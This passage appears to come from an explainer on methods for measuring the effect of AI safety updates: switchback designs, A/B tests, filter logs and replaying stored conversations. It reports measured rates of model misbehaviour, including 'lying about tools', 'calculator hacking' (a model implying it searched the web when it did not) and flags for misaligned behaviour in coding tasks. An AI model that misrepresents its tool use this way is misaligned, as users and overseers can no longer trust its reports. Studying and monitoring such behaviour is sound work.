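Carryover that fades gradually has no obvious cut-off. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, study systems in which it fades at a geometric rate. With standard designs, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long, compared with four times as long without carryover. Discarding the data from a burn-in period after each switch removes most of this difference. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*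 (2024) also considers carryover that stays constant for a time or declines linearly.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution when carryover is large, switching is costly or the system is changing quickly. All three could apply to an AI assistant. The GPT-4o rollback took a day, which suggests that switching between models every day would be impractical, though a system prompt is quicker to change.

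Switching off a safeguard is also harder to defend than a small holdout. It leaves every user without that safeguard on half the days, and people who want harmful outputs may notice and wait for those days. An A/B test seems better in most cases, because a chatbot's users affect one another much less than drivers in the same city do. A switchback makes sense mainly when the developer can't run two versions at once and the harm is minor.

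A developer can measure the immediate effect of a filter that checks finished outputs without using either design. The developer can keep the filter on, record every output it blocks, and grade those outputs as well. The log shows what users would have seen without the filter, but not how they would have behaved afterwards.

### Replaying old conversations

After changing the model itself, a developer can generate the missing record of what the old version would have said. Williams and colleagues tested a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. They sampled user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and cut off each conversation after the sampled message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and the usual graders labelled it.

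A developer could estimate the effect of a safety update by replaying the same conversations with both versions. Both would receive the same traffic mix, so weekday cycles, school holidays and trends in requests could not explain a difference between them. The sample would still need to cover whole weeks for the result to describe a normal week.

Replaying the same conversations can also improve precision. Suppose a developer replays 700,000 conversations through both versions, and the old version gives 280 harmful replies while the new one gives 252. If these counts came from two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the rate ratio would be 0.76 to 1.07. If 200 of the conversations led to harmful replies from both versions, the interval would narrow to 0.83 to 0.98. As in the original case-crossover design, conversations that give the same result both times provide no information about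 the direction of the effect.

OpenAI developed the method for the harder task of predicting a new model's rates in production before its release. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of rate changes of at least 1.5-fold across all tracked categories. In the disallowed-content categories that also had a test with challenging prompts, the simulation got the direction right for 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts.

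Smaller changes were much harder to predict. The full results for those categories imply that the simulation got only 8 of the 14 smaller changes right, and the challenging prompts got 9 right. An update that cuts harm by 10% would be one of these smaller changes. OpenAI reports that the forecast sizes had a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is also too imprecise for such an update.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before release and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had seen the production results. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, but no more accurate overall. It was most useful when rates moved a lot. For lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled, its forecast was 4% too low.

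Its least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Comparing the simulated rate with GPT-5.2's production rate of 11.0 would have predicted an 85% fall, but the rate more than tripled.

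To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / actual rate)

The first factor reflects the change in conversations between the two releases. The second reflects differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that behave differently. The largest errors came mainly from the second factor. If the simulation had copied the service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

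When two replayed versions are compared, a flaw in the simulation that affects both equally would cancel. A flaw in the simulated browser, for example, would not cancel if the new version used the browser much more often. OpenAI has improved its simulated tools by giving the model that imitates them access to the original conversation, the relevant code and past tool responses. A GPT-5.4 judge then mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance and up from 11.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

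Replay is weakest at capturing how users respond. It tests only one reply, so it doesn't show whether the user then gives up, rephrases or calms down. The earlier turns also still contain the old model's replies. If a new model would have calmed a distressed user at the second turn, replaying the tenth turn misses that benefit. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary tests, but those tests forecast overall rates. The result might differ for an update designed to change the course of a conversation.

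Outside researchers can use the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would do better. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

### How the designs compare

The table includes the same-weekday comparison for reference.

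| Design | What it removes | What it assumes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-weekday comparison before and after | Weekday cycle | The rate would otherwise have stayed level | Daily harmful outputs and outputs examined, close to the switch |
| A/B test by user | Weekday cycle, trends and one-off events | Users in one group do not affect the other | User and version for each output, with enough harmful outputs in both groups |
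| Difference-in-differences | Cycles and trends that both groups share | Both rates would have changed by the same percentage | Daily counts before and after, including a similar group without the update |
| Switchback with matched weekdays | Weekday cycle, and trends on average | Carryover is short and the developer knows roughly how long it lasts | A random schedule with many switches |
| Replay with both versions | Differences in traffic mix | The simulation treats both versions as the real service would, and users' reactions matter little | Stored conversations, both versions and working copies of any tools |
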